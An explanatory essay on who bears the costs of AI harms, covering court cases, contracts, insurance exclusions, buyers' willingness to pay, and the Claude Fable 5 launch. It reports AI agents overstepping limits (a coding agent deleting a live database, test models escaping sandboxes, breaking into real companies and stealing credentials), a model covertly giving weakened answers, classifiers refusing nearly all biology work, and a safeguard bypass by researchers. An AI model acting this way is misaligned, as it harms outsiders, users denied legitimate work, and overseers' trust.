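In early 2000, attackers took over large numbers of computers and used them to overwhelm a few well-known websites with traffic. The owners of those computers could have helped prevent such attacks by securing their machines, but the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that they had little reason to. He wrote that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computers, but were unlikely to spend even $1 to stop their computers from attacking Amazon or Microsoft.

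Anderson credits the point to the economist Hal Varian. The amounts were illustrations, not measurements, and they vary between accounts of his argument. A later account, *Information Security Economics*, gives $20 as the amount a person would pay to save their own hard disk.

Even if the claim is right, indifference may not be the reason. Suppose 10,000 hijacked computers do $1 million of damage, or $100 each. Someone who values other people's losses at 9 cents on the dollar should pay up to $9 to keep their computer out of the attack. But if 9,999 computers are enough to bring the website down, securing one achieves nothing, so owners may feel powerless in a way that the buyer of a safer bonnet does not. Also, the victims in Anderson's example are rich companies, and people might pay more to protect a hospital.

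In 2016 attackers used malicious software called Mirai to take over home routers, video recorders and internet-connected cameras, many of which still had their factory passwords. They used this network of hijacked devices, called a *botnet*, to overwhelm websites and internet companies. An infected camera usually kept working, so its owner lost little and had no obvious reason to replace it.

Anderson's argument could explain why camera owners did nothing about Mirai, but ignorance explains it at least as well. Many owners never knew that their cameras had been used in attacks, and few would have thought to ask about passwords when they bought them. So we can't infer from their inaction what they would have paid to prevent the attacks.

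Poor information can also keep people from buying security for themselves. Anderson compares security products to used cars. If half the cars on sale are worth $3,000 and half are worth $1,000, a buyer who can't tell them apart will offer no more than about $2,000. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, so only the bad cars are left on the market. Software makers also have reason to neglect security, because it delays the launch and makes work harder for the developers whose programs attract customers. Both problems can arise whether the harm falls on the buyer or on someone else.

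Anderson's strongest evidence comes from banks. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal from a cash machine, the bank had to prove the customer wrong or bear the loss. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. The machines did much the same job everywhere, but only the American system put the loss on the bank, which was the party able to protect them. Other differences between the countries may have mattered, and the comparison concerns firms rather than people shopping for software.

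Computer owners sometimes protect others without meaning to. In his argument, Varian assumed that a virus would use one person's computer to attack somebody else, as was typical in 2000. If a virus also destroys the owner's files, the owner will want to stop it for selfish reasons, and the same antivirus program may then keep the computer from joining an attack.

For attacks that don't hurt the computer's owner, Varian proposed making network operators pay when harmful traffic comes from their networks. The operators could then press their customers to install protection, or include it in the price of an internet connection.

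## Who bears each kind of AI harm: contracts, courts and insurance

A court ruling or a contract term may shift the cost of an AI harm from a third party to the buyer, or from the buyer to the AI company. Similarly, the law decided whether a bank or its customer bore the loss from a disputed cash machine withdrawal.

Who counts as a third party also depends on who bought the AI system. If an airline buys a chatbot for its website and the chatbot misleads passengers, those passengers are third parties to the purchase, even though they are the airline's customers.

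### Wrong answers

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. But Air Canada didn't accept applications after travel, and it refused the refund. Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

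Before the ruling, the chatbot's error had cost Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars and Air Canada nothing. The airline had gained from it, because Moffatt would not otherwise have bought a full-fare ticket. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The airline had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

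Air Canada also argued that its contract with passengers protected it, but that defense failed because it never produced the relevant terms. An airline that had protective terms and produced them might have won, and the passenger would have borne the cost.

The ruling also shifts the cost back to the company only when somebody makes a claim, and few people go to a tribunal over $650. If the chatbot had misled a hundred passengers in this way and five had claimed, Air Canada would have paid about $4,060 for errors that cost passengers about $65,000.

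Professionals who pass on AI mistakes can find it harder to avoid the cost. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 for relying on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained invented references. In both cases, other people checked the references more closely than anyone usually checks a chatbot's answer to one passenger. The opposing lawyers couldn't find the invented decisions, and Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the invented references in Deloitte's report after the government had published it.

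Buyers can also test for this kind of error before they pay. A law firm, for example, can give a system fifty old research questions and count the false citations. This makes accuracy one of the easier kinds of safety to sell, even when someone other than the buyer is the first to suffer from a mistake.

### Leaks, broken systems and what contracts promise

When an AI *agent*, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, breaks something, it is often the customer's own property. In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to a user, the software investor Jason Lemkin. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. Replit had a reason to act even without a lawsuit, because a coding agent that destroys its customers' work is hard to sell.

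A data leak can harm the buyer of an AI system, other people, or both. A company suffers if its system reveals its secret designs. If a hospital's system reveals patients' records, the patients suffer first, but the hospital also bears a share of the harm through privacy law, the cost of notifying people and the loss of their trust.

Contracts deal with these harms in some detail. AI companies commonly promise to keep business customers' data confidential and not to train models on it. Some offer *zero data retention*, meaning the provider stores none of a customer's inputs or outputs. This protects the buyer from leaks but leaves fewer records for anyone investigating whether a customer has misused the system.

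Service guarantees usually promise that the system will be running, but seldom that its answers will be right. After an outage, a customer may get a credit against the next bill. Software contracts commonly cap what the provider owes, often at about a year's fees. A firm that pays $50,000 a year and loses $2 million when an agent wrecks its records might recover only $50,000. The cap leaves nearly all the harm with the buyer, so the buyer has good reason to choose a safe agent.

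The seller can exclude some risks altogether. In its terms for schools, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclaims responsibility for other companies' features that a school chooses to use through Anthropic's service.

For copyright claims, contracts instead shift the cost from the customer to the AI company. If an AI system copies an author's work, copyright law lets the author, a third party, sue the firm that publishes the copy. Business customers worried about such suits, and in September 2023 Microsoft offered them an *indemnity*, a promise to defend them and pay any damages if its Copilot assistants produced infringing material. Google and OpenAI made similar promises within about two months.

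Microsoft's indemnity applied only to customers who used its built-in content filters. Those filters protect authors, but even a firm with no interest in authors would want to keep them on, because the law could hold it liable for authors' losses and it could lose the indemnity by turning the filters off.

An indemnity also leaves the customer little reason to look for the model that copies least, because the developer has agreed to pay, but it gives the developer more reason to build that model. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its insurance had also not covered all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That settlement was over pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded, so authors recovered their losses from the developer without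 involving its customers.

### Flattery

Some harms fall on the buyer but don't affect what sells, because the buyer can't detect them. For example, a chatbot prone to *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter and agree too readily, may lead its user into a bad investment or a needless quarrel. The user doesn't see the better decision that franker advice would have prompted.

The best evidence on how AI sycophancy affects decisions is more reassuring than most researchers expected. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investing, forecasting the stock market and sharing money. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot, and everyone made a final choice.

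The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. But people who talked to it moved away from their first leaning, on average, compared with people who didn't, and were somewhat more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 percent expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they already favored.

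When the experimenters told the chatbot to flatter more, people shifted less from their first leaning. So flattery affected choices, but the useful information in the advice outweighed it. A less sycophantic chatbot might have helped people more than the ordinary one, and those who got the ordinary one couldn't have known that.

Users seem to notice heavy flattery. They rated the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. That gives companies a reason to avoid heavy flattery, but little reason to remove the milder flattery that people accept.

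The experiment can't show what happens to someone who confides in a chatbot for months. The most serious claims in court concern users' lives. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes a suit in which parents allege that information from a chatbot contributed to their child's suicide. Flattery can also hurt people outside the conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment in which people who consulted a sycophantic AI about a past conflict were less willing to repair it than those who consulted one designed to push back.

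### Discrimination and defamation

An employer that screens job applicants with a biased system may never discover the bias. The good candidates it rejected are working somewhere else, and the people it hired may be capable. Almost all of the immediate harm falls on the rejected applicants, who didn't choose the software and may not know it exists.

Discrimination law returns part of that cost to the employer, which can't escape liability merely because a program made the selection. The software vendor may be liable too. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed an applicant, Derek Mobley, to pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen candidates. The judge accepted that Workday might have acted as the employers' agent. If courts adopt that view, vendors of biased systems will share liability with the employers that use them.

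But applicants have to know enough to complain. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system or the organization behind it. When the harm was tangible and fell on identifiable people, the victims usually complained or sued themselves. When it was spread out or hard to attribute, public-interest groups often had to act for them. The organizations often tried to limit their accountability, for example by denying responsibility or downplaying the harm.

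Even a successful challenge doesn't always make the company pay. European regulators fined Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, for breaking data protection law, but it had no offices or assets in the European Union from which they could collect. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, prominent cases, and most people whom an algorithm turns down never appear in an incident database, so the sample probably makes successful challenges look more common than they are.

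Defamation by AI can also harm people who aren't the product's customers. In March 2025 a solar company sued Google, demanding $110 million, because the AI summary above Google's search results contained a false claim that the company was in legal trouble (AI News, 2025). The company hadn't asked for the summary and searchers hadn't paid for it, so only a lawsuit could make the mistake expensive for Google.

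Such suits can fail. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an embezzler. The journalist who received the false answer hadn't believed it, and Walters couldn't show that it had harmed him. People may find it even harder to prove what happened when readers believe a false answer about them and never tell them.

The number of lawsuits over AI rose by 137 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Patent and copyright claims each made up more than a tenth of the cases. Owners of patents and copyrights can point to a specific right and often have money for lawyers, so they may recover their losses in court more reliably than a rejected applicant would.

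### Criminals who are also customers

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services, and to demand ransoms. That November it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty targets and had succeeded in a few cases.

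These attacks cost Anthropic's other customers little or nothing. A hospital that was robbed can't recover its losses from an accounting firm that uses Claude to draft letters, and has little chance of recovering them from a criminal it can't identify. It may not recover them from the developer either, unless lawmakers extend developers' liability, as some have proposed.

Misuse harms people other than the customer, and honest customers have little power to prevent it by choosing a safer model. If a firm switches to a model with stronger safeguards, criminals can still use the weaker one. The switch affects them only through the small change in the two developers' revenue.

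Safeguards may make the product worse for some honest buyers. Anthropic's filters stop its models from writing attack code, which security testers sometimes need to check their own defenses. A buyer who plans to misuse the product would pay to avoid safeguards.

AI companies put rules against misuse in their contracts. Anthropic's terms for schools let it end a customer's access whenever it believes there is misuse. Few schools would probably ask for that clause, since it protects other people and means the school could lose the service. The developer has its own reasons to want it, such as concern about its reputation and attention from regulators.

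### Agents that enter other people's systems

An AI agent can attack a third party without anyone intending harm. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Reuters reported that the escaped agent had also compromised a customer of Modal Labs, another company.

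Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which the company published on July 30, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Each model was playing capture the flag, a game in which it had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Each was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm running the tests had left the connection open.

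In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took passwords and other credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued the attack even though it recognized that the system was real.

In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library that programmers use. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers, one of which belonged to a security company. Claude stole the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. An internal research model broke into a third organization after scanning about 9,000 targets, but stopped once it concluded that the victim was real.

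Two of the organizations hadn't noticed the break-ins until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third. Victims can't sue over a break-in they don't know about, so if Anthropic had kept quiet, the courts could not have made anyone pay for the harm. Anthropic's customers suffered no direct harm, because the tests ran on separate equipment with no access to customer data.

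These tests used models without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. The tests are therefore better evidence of who gets hurt when an agent goes wrong than of how often customers' agents go wrong. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry, though it considered the risk no longer hypothetical.

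It matters to buyers whether the fault lay in the test or in the model, because a developer can close an open internet connection, but a reckless model may be reckless wherever customers use it. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, meaning the match between what a model does and what its makers intend. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

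*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic had counted four models that had entered outsiders' systems, including one that had accessed an individual's personal information. If a customer's own agent did the same, the victim might sue the customer, the developer or both. The customer would then have a reason to care how the agent treats strangers, provided the victim noticed the break-in and could trace it.

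### What insurers stopped covering

Businesses that fear such claims usually buy liability insurance, which pays when they injure or defame other people or damage their property. Most policies didn't mention AI, so insurers could have to pay for accidents whose risk they had never priced. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" cover with ordinary policies in the early days of hacking, which covered attacks that insurers hadn't considered. Insurers responded by excluding hacking from those policies and selling separate cover for it.

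Insurers began to exclude AI from their policies in 2025. W.R. Berkley introduced an exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to any use of AI, and to a policyholder's failure to spot AI-written material from someone else. Late that year, AIG, Great American and Berkley were seeking regulators' permission to exclude AI claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*.

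In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms most American insurers build on, released optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that five large insurers, including Chubb and Travelers, had filed by April to use these forms or their own equivalents. By mid-year, a review of state filings had found 2,369 records of such exclusions in force across 49 states.

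A filing doesn't show how many customers have lost their cover. In July an executive who helped write the standard exclusions told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Some may decide not to, because a policy that excludes AI is harder to sell to firms that use it every day. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that regulators had approved more than 41 percent of the filings and rejected less than 1 percent.

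The exclusions mainly remove cover for harm to other people, because that is the harm liability insurance covers. A firm may still be insured against its own losses. Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders, notes that cyber or property insurance may pay when an AI failure interrupts a company's business.

Losing liability cover should give a large company a reason to choose a safer system, because it would have to compensate victims out of its own money. A small company might go bankrupt instead. If it has $1 million and owes its victims $10 million, they bear the other $9 million, and the company has no financial reason to consider that $9 million when it chooses a system. A firm that hasn't noticed the new clause removing its cover won't change its behavior until an insurer rejects a claim.

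Separate AI insurance could encourage care more reliably if safer systems cost less to insure. Independent Agent reports that Munich Re and Armilla offer AI cover. A new company, Testudo, also designed a policy for businesses that use generative AI, covering other people's losses from faulty output, defamation, copyright infringement, injury, property damage and leaked data. But Testudo promised customers that they wouldn't face invasive audits, and an insurer that doesn't inspect a system closely can't give much of a discount for making it safer. Testudo also declined to insure AI developers, which have the most control over how safe a model is.

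*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, August 2026) found no replacement for the lost cover among admitted products, meaning those that state regulators license in the ordinary way. Some British insurers, by contrast, were rewriting their policies to cover AI explicitly, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. An insurer could therefore pay for a chatbot error in London that the policyholder would have to pay for in Chicago.

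Insurers most fear a single fault that produces many claims at once. Lyons gives the example of an AI inspection system that passes an entire batch of defective products, turning one bad unit into thousands of identical claims. An executive at the insurance broker Aon, cited by AI News, thought insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company. But thousands of companies that rely on the same model could suffer from the same mistake, and insurers have little past data to estimate how likely that is.

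### Losses nobody could pay

Developers already have trouble insuring themselves against ordinary lawsuits. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money to settle lawsuits instead.

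*Catastrophic misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and causes enormous and perhaps irreversible harm, is far beyond this scale. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

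The threat of liability is weakest for the largest harms, since a developer can't pay more than it owns, and after the worst disasters there might be no court to award damages. Buyers would be among the victims, but each has little reason to pay extra for safety because one purchase barely changes the risk.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the company for writing so much about dangers to shareholders and so little about dangers to everyone else. This is a little unfair, since the warnings do mention harm to the public. But they mention it because it could reduce the value of the shares, and securities law requires no similar document for people who might be harmed but don't own shares.

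Anthropic also warned investors that delaying a release for more safety testing could harm its competitive position and customer relationships. The warning shows that the company considered this possibility worth disclosing, but not that customers have actually left over a delay, because companies list even unlikely risks in investor disclosures to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Company law can give outsiders a little more protection. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. But Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. A stranger harmed by its models would have to sue on other grounds, as with any other company.

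The table sorts the harms by who bears them under current law and typical contracts. "Buyer" here means whoever pays for the AI system, such as the airline in Moffatt's case.

| Harm | Who bears it first | What returns it to the buyer | Can the buyer see it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | The buyer, or the buyer's own customers | Refunds, court awards, professional sanctions | Largely, by testing the system on familiar work |
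| Data leaks | The buyer and the people whose data leak | Privacy law, lost trust | Partly, from the contract's data terms |
| An agent damages the customer's own systems | The buyer | It is already there, and liability caps keep it there | Partly, by trying the agent on copies |
| Copyright infringement | Authors and other owners | Copyright law, unless an indemnity passes the cost to the developer | Rarely |
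| Flattery that worsens decisions | The user | It is already there if the user is the buyer | Rarely, unless the flattery is heavy |
| Discrimination | Rejected applicants and others the system judges | Discrimination law, if victims can trace the harm | Only by checking results across groups |
| Defamation | The person or company described | Defamation law, if the buyer published the statement | Rarely |
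| Misuse by other customers | The victims of the attack or fraud | Almost nothing | Not from the buyer's own use |
| An agent enters outsiders' systems | The outsiders | Lawsuits, if the buyer's agent did it and the victims notice | Rarely |
| Catastrophic misalignment | Everyone, including the buyer | No payment could cover it | No |

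## What AI buyers say they value and how they have acted

Loss of privacy is one of the AI harms in the table that buyers have a selfish reason to prevent. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, estimated what they would pay to prevent it. In June 2026, 1,999 American users of AI assistants each made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option to reject both. The plans differed in price and in whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

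Zou varied the price and the features independently, so the effect of each feature can be compared with the effect of a dollar. Each extra dollar a month made people about 1 percentage point less likely to choose a plan. A promise that no human would review their conversations made them 11.6 points more likely to choose it, so Zou estimated that the promise was worth $11.20 a month to them. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46, and keeping conversations out of training $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

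Nobody paid these sums. More than 80 percent of respondents said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. The dollar figures also exclude choices in which people rejected both plans, and those people may be the least willing to pay for anything. Zou works for Profound, a company that sells marketing software.

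Zou argues that ignorance explains better than indifference why people who worry about privacy do little to protect it. About 60 percent of survey respondents didn't know whether their AI assistant trained on their conversations. Those who did know used more of the tools that protect privacy, such as temporary chats. But people who care more about privacy are more likely to find out about the policy, so the survey can't show that informing the others would make them act the same way.

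Buyers' actions don't match their stated values even when they would be protecting themselves. Few people pay for their own privacy, so if few paid for a safeguard against fraud on strangers, that alone wouldn't show that they cared less about strangers than about themselves. To test that, researchers would have to price both kinds of protection in the same way.

### Putting a price on a stranger's safety

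With a few changes, Zou's experiment could test whether people pay less for safety when the harm falls on someone else. Respondents would read that a fault in an AI assistant creates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that criminals will empty a bank account, and that one of the two plans fixes the fault. Half would read that the account is their own, and half that it belongs to a stranger. Since the loss and its probability are the same, any difference in what the two groups would pay must come from who the victim is.

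The researchers could also measure the effect of futility by telling some people that their own choice decides whether the stranger is safe, and others that the company will fix the fault only if a million customers choose the safer plan. To make the answers more honest, they could give everyone a budget for a real subscription and carry out one of their choices.

The experiment would need a large sample. Buyers in the Zurich laboratory valued each dollar of a stranger's loss at about 9 cents. At that rate, a feature worth $11.20 to someone protecting themselves would be worth about $1 if it protected a stranger equally well. The feature would then shift choices by about 1 percentage point, and a shift that small could easily be due to chance in a sample of roughly 12,000 choices, the number in Zou's survey.

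A dollar a month from each of 100 million subscribers would still bring an AI company $1.2 billion a year, enough to pay for many safeguards that cost little per customer. But few people who value safety at a dollar a month would accept a safeguard that made the product noticeably worse.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 to the public with two new safeguards of this more costly kind, meant mainly to stop people from using it to harm others. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organizations because it is good at hacking.

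One was a set of *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When they flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. The classifiers also looked for attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competing model.

Anthropic's other measure was to keep all customer prompts and model responses for 30 days. Many businesses were used to zero data retention. But a criminal can divide an attack into many requests that each look harmless, and Anthropic argued that it couldn't detect the pattern without records to compare. It promised to log every time a person looked at the data and not to train models on it.

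Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would catch harmless requests and frustrate some users. The classifiers affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but the burden was very uneven. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the testing company Vals AI's questions about biology and cybersecurity. A biologist could hardly use the model for work, though a law firm might never notice the classifiers. A safeguard that burdens only a few customers may lose its maker few sales, even if those customers hate it.

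The classifiers also affected the scores that buyers use to compare models. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93 percent and came second when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as wrong answers, Fable 5 scored 56 percent and came 94th. Its score on Vals AI's overall index barely changed, from 75.1 to 74.9 percent.

The higher science score was more realistic for people using Anthropic's own apps, because Opus 4.8 took over automatically. Developers who built Fable 5 into their own software got a refusal unless they had switched on the fallback. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have retained the foundation's secret questions.

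Another restriction caused more anger, though it affected only about 0.03 percent of traffic. Anthropic had disclosed in a 319-page document that Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Researchers and developers attacked the policy within hours (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). By the next day Anthropic had apologized and decided to make the restriction visible, but did not remove it.

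Some critics didn't believe the hidden restriction was meant to protect anyone. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Such distrust is a different reason for not paying for safety than ignorance, indifference or futility. A customer who cares about strangers and would pay to protect them may still refuse because they think the safeguard really serves the seller.

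### How customers and competitors responded

On June 11, TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reported that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the model's data retention policy. Microsoft worried that staff would share confidential information with the model, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. The Free Press Journal noted that employees could still use other Claude models because those still ran under zero data retention.

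Microsoft gave up a more capable model, at least for a time, rather than let Anthropic store its data. But a large company's lawyers might review any unusual contract term, and because the restriction was temporary, Microsoft could still accept this one.

The next day, Anthropic took the model offline for an unrelated reason. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of its safeguards, and the US government had imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using it. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it kept the model offline for everyone until July 1 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). When the model returned, a new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but flagged more harmless coding requests.

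This interruption makes it hard to measure how customers reacted to the safeguards. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and anyone who stopped using it in June had no choice.

In August Anthropic made Fable 5's biology classifier much less strict. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the change reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which a question is passed to a weaker model, by about 85 percent in testing. At launch the company had knowingly blocked almost all biology questions, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. After the change Fable 5 could explain a patient's lab results, but it still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model.

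Much of the inconvenience to biology users therefore came from launching early, and protecting the public did not require it. If Anthropic is right that the new classifier still catches dangerous requests, more research provided the same protection with far less inconvenience to customers.

Retention was harder to fix. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its retention policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt it. A week after that report, OpenAI announced that it was testing an alternative that would look for suspicious patterns across related conversations and send OpenAI a narrow warning without exposing the conversations. Customers could keep the data on their own infrastructure or let OpenAI store it under encryption keys that the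 customers controlled.

On September 1 Anthropic announced a similar arrangement. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how businesses can store the records in their own cloud accounts, where automated systems search them for signs of serious misuse. Warnings go to the customer's own staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 with zero data retention.

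Members of a banking security group had already spent months working on the design with Anthropic before OpenAI's announcement, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Competition from OpenAI therefore can't have started the project, though the announcement may have added to the pressure behind Anthropic's retreat within two weeks.

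In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed the June policy's 30-day retention as the default for Fable 5 and its two successors, while customer-held storage was reaching businesses in phases.

### What the customers objected to

One interpretation is that businesses put their own privacy ahead of other people's safety. Anthropic had argued that it needed stored records to catch sophisticated attacks, but it let eligible customers go without this storage before the replacement was ready. The classifiers still check each request as it arrives. But if a criminal steals one of these customers' passwords and spreads an attack over several days, Anthropic has less chance of noticing than it would have had under the June policy. Most of that extra risk falls on the victims of the attack rather than on the customer who gets the privacy.

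Help Net Security interprets the same events differently, arguing that customers objected only to who carried out the review. The Stack points out that customers must still accept monitoring under the new system, but they decide where the records are kept. Wells Fargo's security chief said the arrangement was "exactly what we asked for".

The businesses had practical reasons to object to Anthropic holding the data. When another company stores a business's sensitive records, the business may have to notify clients, rewrite contracts and arrange audits. Rules also limit who may read some documents, such as privileged legal papers. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that such obligations had kept banks, health care providers and law firms from adopting the models. Forrester, a research firm, also warned buyers in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5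 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that data kept for safety monitoring might become visible to the government.

The second interpretation fits the September agreement better. The businesses could have held out for permanent zero data retention, but they helped design a system that still monitors them. Their acceptance doesn't show that they wanted to protect strangers, because the same monitoring can reveal stolen passwords that put the customers themselves at risk. Anthropic charges nothing for the monitoring, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage and need staff to handle the warnings.

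The evidence also comes from an unusual group. Anthropic says it worked with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the 100 largest American companies. It chose which of their comments to publish. Help Net Security describes these customers as self-selected large buyers. A small firm with no security staff might have preferred to have Anthropic read the warnings.

A bank's concern for privacy also protects its clients, whose secrets may be in its records and who had no say in which AI system it bought. The banking group's members wanted to know who would hold the data and the encryption keys, what automated review could access, and when a person might look at the data. Banks have to care about this because regulators and contracts hold them responsible for clients' data. None of these questions concerns people whom someone might use the model to attack, and a bank would rarely be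 held responsible for harm to them.

Warning the customer works well when a thief or a rogue employee is using the account, but much less well when the customer is the attacker. The protection for outsiders therefore depends partly on whom Anthropic considers eligible and on the classifiers that apply to everyone.

A clearer test would be to let businesses choose whether to have monitoring, at the same price either way. The monitoring would have to look only for attacks on outsiders, since otherwise a business might choose it to catch thieves using its account. The price of monitoring could then rise until businesses stopped choosing it.

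### The ChatGPT boycott

A little over three months before the Fable 5 launch, consumers turned on OpenAI over a Pentagon contract that changed nothing about how its chatbot worked. The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

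That agreement replaced a contract worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the new agreement included the same core limits that Anthropic had demanded. Many users were not reassured, and "Cancel ChatGPT" spread across social media.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, by Lee (2026) of the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent the next day from the day before. One-star reviews of the app rose by 775 percent. Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store, and on March 2 it overtook ChatGPT in US downloads for the first time. Revenue from subscriptions bought in the Claude app rose by 28 percent on February 27 and by another 25 percent the next day.

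*Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and commercial interests may be more closely aligned than critics assumed. If so, a company that gives up a large customer on principle can gain many small ones.

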